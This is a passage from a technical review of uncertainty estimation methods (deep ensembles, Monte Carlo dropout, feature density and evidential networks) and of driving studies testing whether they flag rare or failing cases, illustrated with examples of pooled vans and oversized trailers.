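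Even the full reference would not flag the van. If every network pools the scenes, networks trained on fresh sets of 1,000 recordings would output braking probabilities that vary by about 0.0014 around 0.002. The variance would be tiny, and almost all of the error would be bias.

### How training and size affect disagreement

Better training can make the problem worse. Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that if training moves every network towards the single best prediction its information allows, disagreement between the networks falls to zero, however much uncertainty remains. In his example, a hidden coin flip sets the probability of "yes" to either 0.9 or 0.1. The training data contains no information about the flip, so the best prediction is 0.5. Knowing the result of the flip would remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty, which is the true epistemic part.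 But in ensembles of eight small networks, the measured epistemic score fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits by the end.

The networks in this example all predict 50%, so their total entropy is high and a monitor could flag it. But for the pooled vans, the best single prediction is 99.8% "carry on", and well-trained networks that all converge on it look certain. Occasional examples may not help much. In Young's task, at least a quarter of the original epistemic uncertainty remains if the dataset contains fewer than about 0.78 informative examples on average.

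This theorem best describes networks trained across many related tasks. For an ordinary ensemble trained on one dataset, Young considers a second case, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. In a linear model with 60 weights and 20 examples, disagreement on unfamiliar inputs was proportional to the square of the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling that scale would quadruple the epistemic score without any change in the data.

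In theory, a larger network should have a higher epistemic score, because it can fit the same examples in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested this with ensembles of ten networks and with Monte Carlo dropout, varying network size and the number of training images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, larger networks had lower epistemic scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the score dropped for large networks trained on few images, where the researchers had expected a peak. They call this drop the "epistemic uncertainty hole". In that region, the score was worse than chance at separating CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, which the networks had never seen.

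Fellaji and Pennerath tested large networks with few examples by reducing the whole training set, and they averaged the scores over all test images. They did not test a rare group inside a large dataset, so their experiment only loosely resembles a driving network facing a rare trailer.

Nobody has established what causes the hole. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, suggests that a wide network behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Averages vary less than their parts, so two wide networks would differ little even if the smaller networks inside them differed a lot. To test this, he extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network trained on MNIST, choosing them to be as different as possible while still fitting the training data. Their disagreement recovered most of the epistemic score of a real ensemble. Kirsch notes that this fits his hypothesis but does not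 prove it, and choosing the smaller networks for their diversity probably increased their disagreement.

*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) gives a more exact result for a simpler model, a network with random fixed features in which training adjusts only the last layer. When such networks have more features than training examples, the variance between their predictions equals the expected squared difference between the predictions of one network and an infinitely wide one. If the result carries over to driving networks, low disagreement about a trailer's length would mean that a wider network trained on the same ten trailers would predict much the same length, but it would not show how training on a thousand more trailers would change the prediction.

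Whether disagreement shrinks as networks grow depends on the design of the network and on how researchers approximate the posterior. Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, found that epistemic scores fell as vision transformers grew. In ResNets, another family of image networks, the scores rose with size under one approximation of the posterior and hardly changed with dropout.

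The most detailed measurements come from language models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, compared models of similar size and measured their disagreement by how much averaging their predictions lowered the loss. The rest of the reducible loss, including errors that all the models share, is "invisible" to disagreement. They fitted

$$\text{disagreement} \propto N^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.08\text{–}0.20$$

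where N is the number of weights. A tenfold increase in size thus reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%. The invisible part fell faster, by roughly 32% to 53%, so disagreement captured a growing share of a shrinking error. That result is better news for ensembles than the uncertainty hole, although the share depends on an uncertain estimate of how much loss no model could avoid. It is also an average over ordinary text, so a rare kind of sentence could still have an error that is almost entirely shared.

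### Ranking errors by disagreement

A defender of ensembles can reply that an alarm only requires wrong outputs to get higher uncertainty scores than right ones, even if the scores themselves are inaccurate. If every score fell by half, engineers could halve the threshold and flag the same cases.

There is good evidence that disagreement between models can help identify errors and unfamiliar inputs. Fellaji and Pennerath found that when an ensemble of ResNets was trained on at least a thousand images, the images it misclassified had clearly higher epistemic uncertainty scores on average than those it classified correctly. In Kirsch's tests on MNIST, wider networks disagreed less but became slightly better at separating digits from pictures of clothing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement between larger language models ranked passages by estimated reducible error better than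 a single model's entropy did.

Lower scores overall are harmless only if the order of the cases stays the same, and shared bias changes that order. A case that all the networks get wrong in the same way scores below an ordinary case that they get right with small differences, so a threshold low enough to catch the first would also flag most of the ordinary cases. The tests above average over many errors, most of which probably lie near a boundary between two common classes, where random starts make a difference. Their good results may therefore not carry over to ten trailers.

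### Making the members differ on rare cases

One remedy is to train each network on a different random resample of the data. If each resample draws, with replacement, as many examples as the dataset contains, any one example is missing from about 37% of the resamples. If the dataset contains one trailer of an unusual design, and a network recognises a similar trailer only if it trained on that one, then on average about six networks out of ten would get the next such trailer right and four would get it wrong. That disagreement gives nearly the maximum epistemic score.

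Developers would have to resample whole encounters rather than individual frames. A trailer that stays in view for 200 frames is almost never missing from a random draw of frames, so every member would train on it. Resampling also exposes only the cases that networks get right when they have the examples. It would not expose the pooled vans, because networks trained on different resamples would all output a braking probability below about 1%.

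Resampling also leaves each member with fewer distinct examples, which is a drawback when there are only ten trailers. Dern and colleagues cite several studies in which resampling harmed ensembles of large networks. In the table above, training on resampled data did not raise the epistemic variance, and Jiménez and colleagues conclude that it still underestimates the total. Their results are averages, so they cannot show whether resampling helps on isolated rare examples, where the argument for it is strongest.

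Models trained separately from the start disagree more than models that share part of their training. A common way to save computation is to train one network most of the way and then continue it several times with the data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that splitting halfway through training loses about 63% of the disagreement between fully separate runs, and splitting with a tenth of the training left loses about 82%. They also tried rewarding the networks for disagreeing, which increased disagreement mainly by making the individual models worse.

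Using models from different developers may not prevent shared errors either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models from the same developer, but also for models that were individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and its preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a different architecture might not make the mistakes more diverse. Driving networks have narrower tasks and different data, so these results are a reason to test them for shared errors but don't show how common those errors are in driving.

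The more direct remedy for a lost cue is to make some members use different features, but removing an input at random may achieve little. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes eight models trained to predict Californian house prices, each without one of the input variables. Four of them still made strongly correlated errors, because the inputs they shared were enough to predict most of the price. Similarly, a van detector that loses the colour channel could still rely on the absence of an upright figure.

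Ensemble members are more likely to differ if they use separate sensors. A white trailer against a bright sky can cause errors in every camera network, whereas a lidar network would receive measurements of laser light reflected from the trailer's side. But if both kinds of network train on recordings of the same ten trailers and treat them as ordinary trucks, they can still both predict eight metres.

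## Ensembles and dropout tested in driving

Researchers have mostly used simulators to test whether disagreement between networks predicts driving failures, because a simulated crash does no damage and can be repeated. Many of these tests put the car in weather or on roads that its training data lacked. The tests in familiar traffic are more relevant to rare cases, but almost none of them relate the uncertainty score to how common each situation was.

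### From a camera frame to a score

Suppose a network steers a car from camera images. With Monte Carlo dropout, each pass over an image switches off a randomly chosen set of units, say 5% of them, and produces a steering angle. The car uses the average angle, and the variance is the uncertainty score. Angles of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 degrees have an average of 2 and a variance of 0.4. Angles of −10, 2, 3, 3 and 12 degrees have the same average but a variance of about 49.

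A deep ensemble gets its angles from separate networks, each of which processes the image once. The rest of the calculation is the same, but the costs differ:

| Method | Training runs | Sets of weights in memory | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dropout with K passes | 1 | 1 | K |
| Ensemble of M networks | M | M | M |

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) timed ensembles and dropout on a small steering network, using an ordinary processor. An ensemble of five networks took 2.5 milliseconds per image, and one of 50 took 17.7. Dropout took 13.6 milliseconds with 32 passes and 46.9 with 128. One pass took between 0.35 and 0.5 milliseconds with either method, so the smaller ensembles were faster only because they used fewer passes.

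Each of those networks took up only 4.7 megabytes, so 50 were easy to store. Ensembles of larger networks are harder to run. In *Long-Tail Prediction Uncertainty Aware Trajectory Planning for Self-driving Vehicles*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2022) ran a planner with ten prediction networks at ten updates a second on a computer with one graphics card. By their estimate, the ensemble needed ten times the computation of a single network, although the ten could run in parallel.

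Sharing layers between ensemble members reduces computation. *GroupEnsemble* (2026), which compares uncertainty methods for object detection, varies only the decoder (a late part of the detector) and sometimes the output layers, so the earlier layers could run once for all members. But if the shared layers discard the cue that marks a rare case, no member can recover it.

Each pass of an object detector produces a list of boxes instead of one number, so the program has to decide which boxes from different passes belong to the same object before it can compute a variance. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) did this by clustering nearby boxes of the same class in recorded scenes from nuScenes. The clustering worked poorly in crowded scenes, where it can easily mix up the boxes of neighbouring pedestrians. Both dropout and ensembles gave mostly overconfident uncertainty estimates and did worse than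 methods that need only one pass. Adding more passes increased the computation without improving the results.

### Snow, roundabouts and faulty networks

Grewal and colleagues tested lane keeping in the Udacity simulator. The car drove around a track at 30 miles an hour, and leaving the track counted as a failure. They trained the steering networks on more than 32,000 images of sunny driving and examined 265 failures from three sources: extreme conditions, such as snow at night; milder rain, fog or snow; and faulty steering networks in sunny conditions, for example ones that were inadequately trained.

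To set the alarm, they collected uncertainty scores on sunny laps, fitted a probability distribution to them and chose a threshold that sunny scores should rarely exceed. They then checked whether the score exceeded the threshold one, two or three seconds before each failure. The table gives averages over these three lead times. Precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and recall is the share of failures that were preceded by an alarm.

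| Method | Extreme conditions: precision / recall | Milder weather: precision / recall | Faulty networks: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 networks | 42% / 100% | 91% / 89% | 100% / 92% |
| 10 networks | 42% / 100% | 96% / 92% | 100% / 95% |
| 50 networks | 100% / 100% | 91% / 90% | 98% / 93% |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 22% / 96% | 26% / 83% | 63% / 95% |

According to the paper's abstract, ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms, even with few networks. The table supports this for faulty networks, but in extreme conditions, 58% of the alarms from ensembles of five or ten networks were false. In milder weather, the five-network ensemble's recall was 100% one second before the failure but only 70% three seconds before, when a warning would be more useful. The researchers chose the threshold that worked best for each method on these same tests, so a threshold fixed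 in advance would probably do worse.

None of the three sources involved rare events that the networks had seen in training. Weather shifts accounted for 51 of about 70 simulated drives, though the paper does not split the 265 failures by source. Snow was out-of-distribution because it was absent from the training data. The drives with faulty networks took place on familiar sunny roads that had nothing rare about them.

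Grewal and colleagues trained new networks for their ensembles but took the drives from earlier studies, so the ensembles seem to have scored images from drives in which a different network was steering. When a badly steered car drifts towards the edge of the track, networks that work properly may disagree about how to bring it back. Such disagreement is a useful alarm, but these drives do not test whether an ensemble disagrees when its own members are wrong.

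In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) tested ensembles on new road layouts in CARLA, another driving simulator. They trained planners in one town and tested them on roundabouts, hills and oddly angled turns absent from the training data. They measured uncertainty as the variance in the planned path's log-likelihood across ensemble members. Measured four seconds before each of 50 crashes, this variance was a useful warning, but a single network's likelihood was not.

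They also had the car choose the path that looked best under the most pessimistic member of the ensemble. This raised the success rate on roundabouts from 20% with a single network to 42%. This test also used unfamiliar roads, where networks trained from different random starts can disagree more than on a rare scene that every member treats as ordinary.

### Confident failures in 113,000 episodes

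*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to the problem of rare events inside the training distribution. The researchers trained one network to drive all the vehicles in simulated traffic on maps from Waymo's recordings, then tested it on 10,000 held-out maps from the same collection, so the conditions were broadly in-distribution. The network received the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, which rules out perception errors. An episode counted as a failure if the vehicle collided, left the road or did not finish.

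The score came from five dropout passes. On pass k, the network outputs a value estimate Vₖ, which predicts the future reward, and a set of action probabilities πₖ. With V̄ and π̄ as the averages over the passes, the score is

$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(V_k-\bar V)^2} \;+\; \Big[H(\bar\pi)-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}H(\pi_k)\Big]$$

The first term is the standard deviation of the value estimates, and the second is the mutual information from the entropy split. Adding them mixes units of reward with units of information, so doubling the reward scale would change the relative weight of the two terms.

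Marvi and colleagues sorted about 113,000 episodes, one per vehicle, into tenths by this score. The failure rate rose steadily from 1.01% in the lowest tenth to 14.96% in the highest. With about 11,300 episodes in each tenth, that is about 114 failures in the lowest and 1,690 in the highest. The failures in the lowest tenth are confident errors, meaning the vehicle failed even though the dropout passes agreed unusually well.

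The score clearly helps predict failure, but many failures occur outside the top tenth. Since the failure rate never fell from one tenth to the next, the other nine tenths must contain at least 1,027 failures. An alarm that flagged only the top tenth would miss at least 38% of all failures, and 85% of the episodes it flagged would be successful.

The paper does not break the 114 confident errors down by type of situation. Because the network controlled every vehicle on the map, some errors may involve a vehicle that drove normally until another one ran into it. Others may be rare manoeuvres, which would be hard to spot in the failure rate. A manoeuvre that occurred once in 10,000 episodes would appear about 11 times in the test. Even if all 11 ended in confident failure, they would raise the failure rate in the lowest tenth only from 0.91% to 1.01%.

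The researchers also converted the score into a probability of failure, using a formula they fitted to 1,000 training maps. On the held-out maps, the expected calibration error was just 0.014, but that average would hardly change if the formula were badly wrong about those 11. The test sorted whole episodes, so it does not show whether the score rose early enough for a car to react.

Dropout also made the driving worse. Adding it to an otherwise standard network lowered the share of vehicles that reached their goal without a collision from 99.29% to 98.50%, more than doubling the failure rate. Marvi and colleagues raised the share to 99.41% by using the uncertainty score in training. They rewarded half the vehicles for increasing their neighbours' uncertainty, which exposed the network to more difficult traffic. This training concentrates on situations where the score can rise, so it may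 do little for errors that leave the score low.

They point out that the finished network needs only one pass per decision, with no extra computation on the road. But a single pass gives no dropout score, so a car that used the score as an alarm would need all five passes.

### Many plans from one network

Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, generated 128 candidate plans with a single network. Their planner uses diffusion, which starts with random noise and refines it step by step into a path, so different noise gives different paths. The uncertainty score is the variance of the speeds implied by the 128 paths.

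Refining many candidate paths adds little computing time because a graphics card can refine them all at once. On the card used in the tests, the system processed 29.0 frames a second with 128 candidates and 29.8 with one. Increasing the number of refinement steps from two to 16 slowed it far more, to 15.1 frames a second.

All the plans come from the same weights, despite the word "ensemble" in the title. Their spread mainly reflects the variety of driving the network learned from its examples, such as sometimes waiting and sometimes going. Wintel and colleagues acknowledge that the variance cannot separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

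They drove the system through 36 routes in CARLA, in the six towns that supplied its training data, and looked at the 100 moments with the highest scores. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, often while changing lanes or crossing a junction. The other 17 had no visible cause. Seven of the 100 involved a collision and nine more unsafe driving, such as cutting off traffic or stopping for no reason.

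The count describes only the 100 highest scores, so it doesn't measure how many dangerous moments had low ones. The paper's other results allow a rough estimate. The routes averaged 1.5 kilometres, the system completed about 92% of their length, and it hit other vehicles 1.10 times per kilometre. A typical run would therefore include about 55 such collisions, and the seven in the top 100 would be about one in eight of them.

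Wintel and colleagues also made the car brake whenever the variance passed a threshold. On a second set of routes, in towns outside the training data, this rule reduced collisions with vehicles from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre. The driving score rose from 76.4 to 78.1 out of 100, though it varied by four or five points between runs. Simply driving more slowly raised the score by a similar amount but caused more timeouts, which is some evidence that the rule braked at the right moments. In the training towns, the rule reduced collisions slightly but did not improve the driving score.

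They also report that the planner missed some safety-critical situations, possibly because the training data had too few examples of them and those examples were one-sided. The planner could fail in the same way when it meets the van with a child's feet beneath it, with all 128 plans continuing to drive.

### Does scarce data raise the variance?

Zhou and colleagues built their planner on the theory that scarce data makes networks disagree. They wrote that the variance "is expected to be high" in rare cases, and then tested whether a planner that relies on this is safer. The car had to turn left across traffic at a CARLA junction without traffic lights, and a failure was a planned path that led to a collision. Each network in the ensemble predicted where the surrounding vehicles would go. The planner gave each candidate path 𝒯 a cost C that became infinite if the path led to a collision under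 prediction pₘ, and chose the path with the best worst case:

$$\mathcal{T}^{*} = \arg\min_{\mathcal{T}}\;\max_{m}\;C(\mathcal{T}, p_m)$$

If nine networks predict that an oncoming vehicle will turn right and one predicts that it will cut across the car's lane, the planner has to allow for both.

In this study, unlike the other driving studies, the researchers counted how often each driving case occurred in the training data. They then rebuilt the same cases for the test, so the networks failed in situations they had seen in training, some of them only rarely. A single network produced most of its unsafe plans in the rare cases, and the ensemble produced far fewer of them.

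| | 1 network | 2 networks | 5 networks | 10 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plans | 98.09% | 99.23% | 99.61% | 99.65% |
| Average speed, all cases (m/s) | 6.89 | 6.66 | 5.91 | 5.63 |
| Average speed, commonest tenth of cases (m/s) | 6.38 | 6.35 | 6.33 | 6.27 |
| Reduction in average error of the best prediction | 0% | 0.29% | 15.01% | 23.58% |

The study plots safety, but not variance, against the frequency of each case, so it doesn't test the assumption directly. The speeds support it indirectly. With ten networks, the average speed fell by 18% over all cases but by less than 2% in the most common tenth of cases. The planner slows down when the predictions cover more of the road, so the networks probably agreed about common cases and disagreed more about others.

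The bottom row is weaker evidence than it looks. The best of ten predictions can never be worse than the first one alone, so the error would fall somewhat even if the extra predictions were random. Going from one network to two brought almost three quarters of the gain in safety but reduced the error of the best prediction by just 0.29%. A planner that had become more cautious in general would explain this at least as well as better predictions would, although an average over all cases could hide large improvements in a few rare ones. Testing a single-network planner slowed to the same average speed would have helped distinguish these explanations.

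Rebuilding the training cases also made the test easier, because the networks may have memorised some of them. The remaining 0.35% of unsafe plans may include cases where all ten networks made the same mistake, but the paper does not examine them separately.

### Recorded traffic and the missing breakdown

Recorded traffic contains odd behaviour that a simulator's designers might not think to include. In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, a study of recorded traffic, Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023) compared several uncertainty scores as warnings of wrong predictions. They concluded that the scores were promising but "should be used with caution".

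Thuremella, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction*, combined three existing predictors, AutoBot, Wayformer and MTR, which differ in design and have between 1.5 million and 60 million weights. They tested them on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another collection of recorded city driving. They define the "long tail" as the tenth of cases in which a given model made its largest errors, so the term refers to difficult cases, which are not necessarily rare.

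They found that 15% to 18% of each model's worst cases were also among the worst for both of the others, and that about a third were not shared with either. They take this as a sign that the models have different strengths. It also shows that even predictors with different designs have many of their worst cases in common, because if the three sets were unrelated, only 1% of each would belong to all three and 81% would not be shared. An ensemble of identical designs would probably share more.

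Sharing a difficult case is not the same as sharing a wrong answer, since one model might predict a left turn and another a right turn. To measure such disagreement, Thuremella and colleagues compute the covariance matrix Σ of the three predicted positions, which describes how far they spread in each direction, and turn it into a confidence:

$$c = \frac{1}{1+\det \Sigma}$$

The determinant measures the area over which the predictions spread, so it is zero if they all lie on one line. If the three models place a lorry 10, 20 and 40 metres ahead in the same straight lane, the confidence is 1, although the models disagree by up to 30 metres about where the lorry will be, and therefore about when the lane will be clear. Adding the variances in the two directions would avoid this problem. The paper supports its claim that disagreement is high in the tail only with example scenes.

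Few published tests on recorded driving, if any, report an ensemble or dropout score separately for common and rare scenarios. *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning* (2026), which uses web videos of travel through cities, describes part of what such a test would need. It writes a model's average risk as

$$R = \sum_z p(z)\,r(z)$$

where p(z) is how often a pattern z of surroundings and movement occurs in the data, and r(z) is the model's average planning error on that pattern. Keeping the two apart distinguishes rare patterns from difficult ones. A test of epistemic scores would add a third quantity for each pattern, the average uncertainty score, and check whether it rises as p(z) falls while r(z) stays about the same.

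It would also need enough examples of each pattern. If a score flagged seven out of ten failures on oversized trailers, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate would run from about 35% to 93%. Pooling many kinds of rare vehicle could narrow that range, but the pooled result could again hide a kind that the score never flags.

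## Density, evidential and learned error scores tested in driving

Ensembles and dropout compare several predictions for the same scene, so their uncertainty scores stay low when all the predictions share the same mistake. Other scores need only one prediction. Density scores measure how far an input lies from the training data, evidential scores come from a network that outputs the amount of evidence behind its answer, and learned error scores come from a second model trained to predict the first one's errors.

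### Distance from the training data

A classifier's last hidden layer turns an input x into a list of numbers z, the features from which the final layer computes its class scores. After training, a program can run through the training set and fit a bell curve to the features of each class. The density of a new input is then

$$q(z)=\sum_c \pi_c\,\mathcal{N}(z;\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$$

where π_c is the share of training examples in class c, μ_c is the average of their features and Σ_c describes how the features spread around that average. A low density means that few training examples had similar features, so it serves as the epistemic score. The entropy of the softmax output serves as the aleatoric score, but only where the density is high, because softmax probabilities far from the training data are extrapolations.

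A distant shape that could be a pedestrian or a signpost should have a high entropy, and also a high density because the training data contains many such shapes. A moose should have a low density whatever its entropy. An oversized trailer could also have a low density even if ten networks all label it an eight-metre truck with 90% confidence, because density does not depend on the networks' predictions.

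The density assigned to a trailer depends partly on the density model. With a single bell curve fitted to all trucks, a trailer's density depends on its distance from the average truck, and ten trailers among thousands of trucks hardly move the curve. A more flexible model, such as the normalizing flow that Jiang and colleagues used for offline mining, can fit a small peak to the ten trailers, because they are training data too. If this peak has the same shape as the peak for 100,000 ordinary vehicles but is 10,000 times lower, the trailers' log density is 9.2 lower.

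The number of features determines whether anyone would notice this. For a bell curve in d dimensions, the log density of ordinary examples has a standard deviation of √(d/2), which is 2.2 for ten features and 8 for 128. With ten features, about one ordinary vehicle in 600 would have a lower density than the average trailer, compared with about one in eight with 128 features.

### Feature collapse

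All of this assumes that a trailer's features differ from those of an ordinary truck. Training a classifier rewards features that separate the labels, but both vehicles are labeled "truck", so the loss does not rise if their features become the same. Researchers call it feature collapse when clearly different inputs end up with nearly the same features. A trailer whose features are close to those of ordinary trucks has high density and low entropy, so both scores would indicate a familiar and easy case. The pooled vans have the same problem.

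One remedy is to train the network so that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs:

$$L_1\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower bound keeps different inputs apart, and the upper bound stops tiny input changes from moving the features far. Engineers approximate the lower bound with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output so that information can pass through. For the upper bound, they limit how much each layer can stretch its input. Many residual networks still lose information when they shrink an image, because the shortcut path keeps only one position from each two-by-two patch. Averaging the four positions keeps some information from each.

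These bounds measure distance between inputs, which for a camera means differences between pixels. A child's feet might cover 500 of an image's two million pixels, while a different colour of van would change tens of thousands. The lower bound therefore guarantees only that the feet change the features slightly, and the van's colour could change them much more. The bound also holds only approximately, because a network that compresses two million pixels into a few hundred features cannot preserve every difference.

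### Benchmarks with unknown objects

Driving benchmarks have tested density scores mainly on objects from outside the known classes. Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, distinguish these objects from anomalies, their term for rare instances of known classes, such as an unusual type of vehicle. Both benchmarks in their survey contain only obstacles outside the 19 Cityscapes classes. LostAndFound-NoKnown has 1,043 test images with seven categories of obstacle, and the SegmentMeIfYouCan Obstacle Track has 327 images with 31 different obstacles.

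The task is to give every pixel a score that separates obstacles from everything else. Since obstacle pixels are scarce, the survey reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random scores give an AUPRC equal to the obstacles' share of the pixels. The survey also reports the false positive rate at the threshold that detects 95% of obstacle pixels.

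| Score | LostAndFound: AUPRC | LostAndFound: false positives | Obstacle Track: AUPRC | Obstacle Track: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature density | 61.7% | 10.4% | 0.8% | 46.4% |
| Softmax confidence | 30.1% | 33.2% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 36.8% | 35.6% | 4.9% | 50.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 2.9% | 82.0% | 1.1% | 77.2% |
| Highest AUPRC in the survey | 85.4% | 1.2% | 95.1% | 0.1% |

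Density was far better than ensembles or dropout on LostAndFound but the worst of all on the Obstacle Track. LostAndFound resembles Cityscapes in its cameras, lighting and location, whereas the Obstacle Track includes snow and night scenes. The road itself probably had a low density in those scenes, so the obstacles no longer stood out. A density score measures how unfamiliar a scene is but does not identify which unfamiliar features matter for driving. Some of the differences may also arise because the methods in the survey do not all use the same underlying network.

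The six methods with the highest AUPRC on the Obstacle Track all used outlier exposure. In this technique, developers train the network on stand-ins for unknown objects, often cut out of other photographs and pasted onto the road. Shoeb and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to the stand-ins and miss obstacles that do not resemble them. The technique could even make rare known objects harder to flag. The ten trailers carry a known label, so the network learns to treat them as familiar, which pushes their scores down.

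### Evidence for each class

An evidential network estimates its epistemic uncertainty directly, in the same pass as its answer. Instead of one set of class probabilities, it outputs a distribution over possible sets. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, which for C classes is

$$\mathrm{Dir}(p\mid\alpha)=\frac{1}{B(\alpha)}\prod_{c=1}^{C}p_c^{\alpha_c-1},\qquad \alpha_c=e_c+1$$

where B(α) is a constant that makes the total probability one, and e_c is the evidence for class c, a number that the network outputs and that cannot be negative. Writing α₀ for the sum of the α values, the average probability of class c is α_c/α₀. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, use C/α₀ as the epistemic score, which is 1 when there is no evidence and approaches 0 as evidence accumulates.

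Suppose the classes are truck, car and cyclist.

| Evidence (truck, car, cyclist) | Average probabilities | Epistemic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.10 |
| 2, 0, 0 | 60%, 20%, 20% | 0.60 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 93%, 3%, 3% | 0.10 |

The first two rows have the same probabilities, but only the second has evidence to support them. That row could describe a kind of blurred shape that is common in the training data and belongs to each class equally often.

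If the evidence were a count of similar training examples, the Dirichlet distribution would be the same posterior calculated earlier for the vans. The epistemic score would be 0.5 if the network separated the two scenes with a child's feet from the others, but 0.002 if it pooled all 1,000. Even a perfect count would therefore leave pooled rare cases unflagged.

### Why the evidence is not a count

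The training data contains class labels but no correct values for the evidence. The standard loss takes the usual negative logarithm of the true class's probability and averages it over the Dirichlet distribution, which gives

$$\mathcal{L}=\psi(\alpha_0)-\psi(\alpha_{\text{true}})$$

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large values. If the three-class network puts evidence e on the correct class and none on the others, this simplifies to 1/(1+e) + 1/(2+e). The loss is 1.5 with no evidence, 0.58 with evidence of 2, 0.07 with 27 and 0.007 with 297. It keeps falling as the evidence grows, even if the training set has only one example of the kind.

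Yu and colleagues attribute the general objection to Viktor Bengs and co-authors, who argued in 2022 that training on class labels with this loss pushes the Dirichlet distribution towards a sharp peak, giving a false impression of certainty. Yu and colleagues also prove that the loss equals, up to a constant, the predicted distribution's distance from a target distribution with one unit of evidence, plus the predicted distribution's entropy. Minimising the loss therefore also narrows the prediction. This applies to ambiguous scenes too, because spreading the probabilities around their average always raises the average negative logarithm.

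Developers usually add a penalty for narrow distributions, which stops the evidence from growing without limit. If the penalty applies to each example, the loss and the penalty both scale with the number of copies, so the best value of evidence is the same for ten identical trailers as for 10,000. That value depends on the penalty's strength. The loss therefore does not make the evidence a count of examples, though scarcity can still affect the score indirectly, because the network may fit rare examples less well or training may end before it has fitted them.

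A posterior network deals with this by computing the evidence from the density at z, which it multiplies by a scaling factor, such as the number of training examples, and divides among the classes. Ten trailers in a region of their own would then have little evidence. If feature collapse places them among ordinary trucks, they would have as much evidence as the trucks.

*Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2025) combines density and evidential methods for road scenes. A normalizing flow outputs evidence that each pixel is known or unknown, and the spread of the resulting two-class distribution is used both in training and as a score. On one set of pasted-in objects, the method's AUPRC was 56.3%, compared with 19.4% for Monte Carlo dropout. Adding it to a strong existing detector had a much smaller effect, raising the AUPRC from 92.5% to 93.8%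 on those objects and lowering it from 96.9% to 96.3% on the Obstacle Track. Training used 46,751 outlier images, and all the test objects belonged to unknown classes.

### A map of the road from above

The benchmark by Yu and colleagues is the broadest driving test of evidential outputs. Its networks turn images from cameras around the car into an overhead map that gives each cell a class, such as "vehicle" or "not vehicle". It covers three network designs, two real driving datasets and one simulated dataset. It compares evidential networks with ensembles of three networks, dropout with ten passes, and two scores computed from an ordinary network's outputs.

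The researchers tested whether each method's aleatoric score was higher on misclassified cells of known classes. On nuScenes, with the Lift-Splat-Shoot design, the ensemble had an AUROC of 0.946 and a single network's entropy had 0.941. Evidential networks reached 0.819 with the standard loss and 0.873 with a new loss that gives less weight to examples the network already fits well. The methods ranked in the same order with a second design. No method's AUPRC exceeded 0.33 on this task, so a large share of the flags would be false at most thresholds, even for the methods with an AUROC above 0.9.

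The test for unknown objects used the epistemic scores instead. The researchers treated motorcycles as an unknown class and checked whether motorcycle cells had higher scores than ordinary cells. In a second version, they trained the evidential network to output no evidence for bicycles, which stood in for unknown objects. The energy score in the table comes from adding up the exponentials of a network's raw class scores.

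| Score | Bicycles as stand-ins | AUROC, Lift-Splat-Shoot | AUPRC, Lift-Splat-Shoot | AUROC, second design | AUPRC, second design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | No | 0.584 | 0.0005 | 0.728 | 0.0006 |
| Ensemble variance | No | 0.385 | 0.0002 | 0.478 | 0.0002 |
| Dropout variance | No | 0.411 | 0.0002 | 0.384 | 0.0002 |
| Evidential, standard loss | No | 0.717 | 0.0008 | 0.661 | 0.0005 |
| Energy | Yes | 0.774 | 0.047 | 0.839 | 0.021 |
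| Evidential, standard loss | Yes | 0.889 | 0.315 | 0.921 | 0.212 |
| Evidential, new method | Yes | 0.929 | 0.335 | 0.928 | 0.269 |

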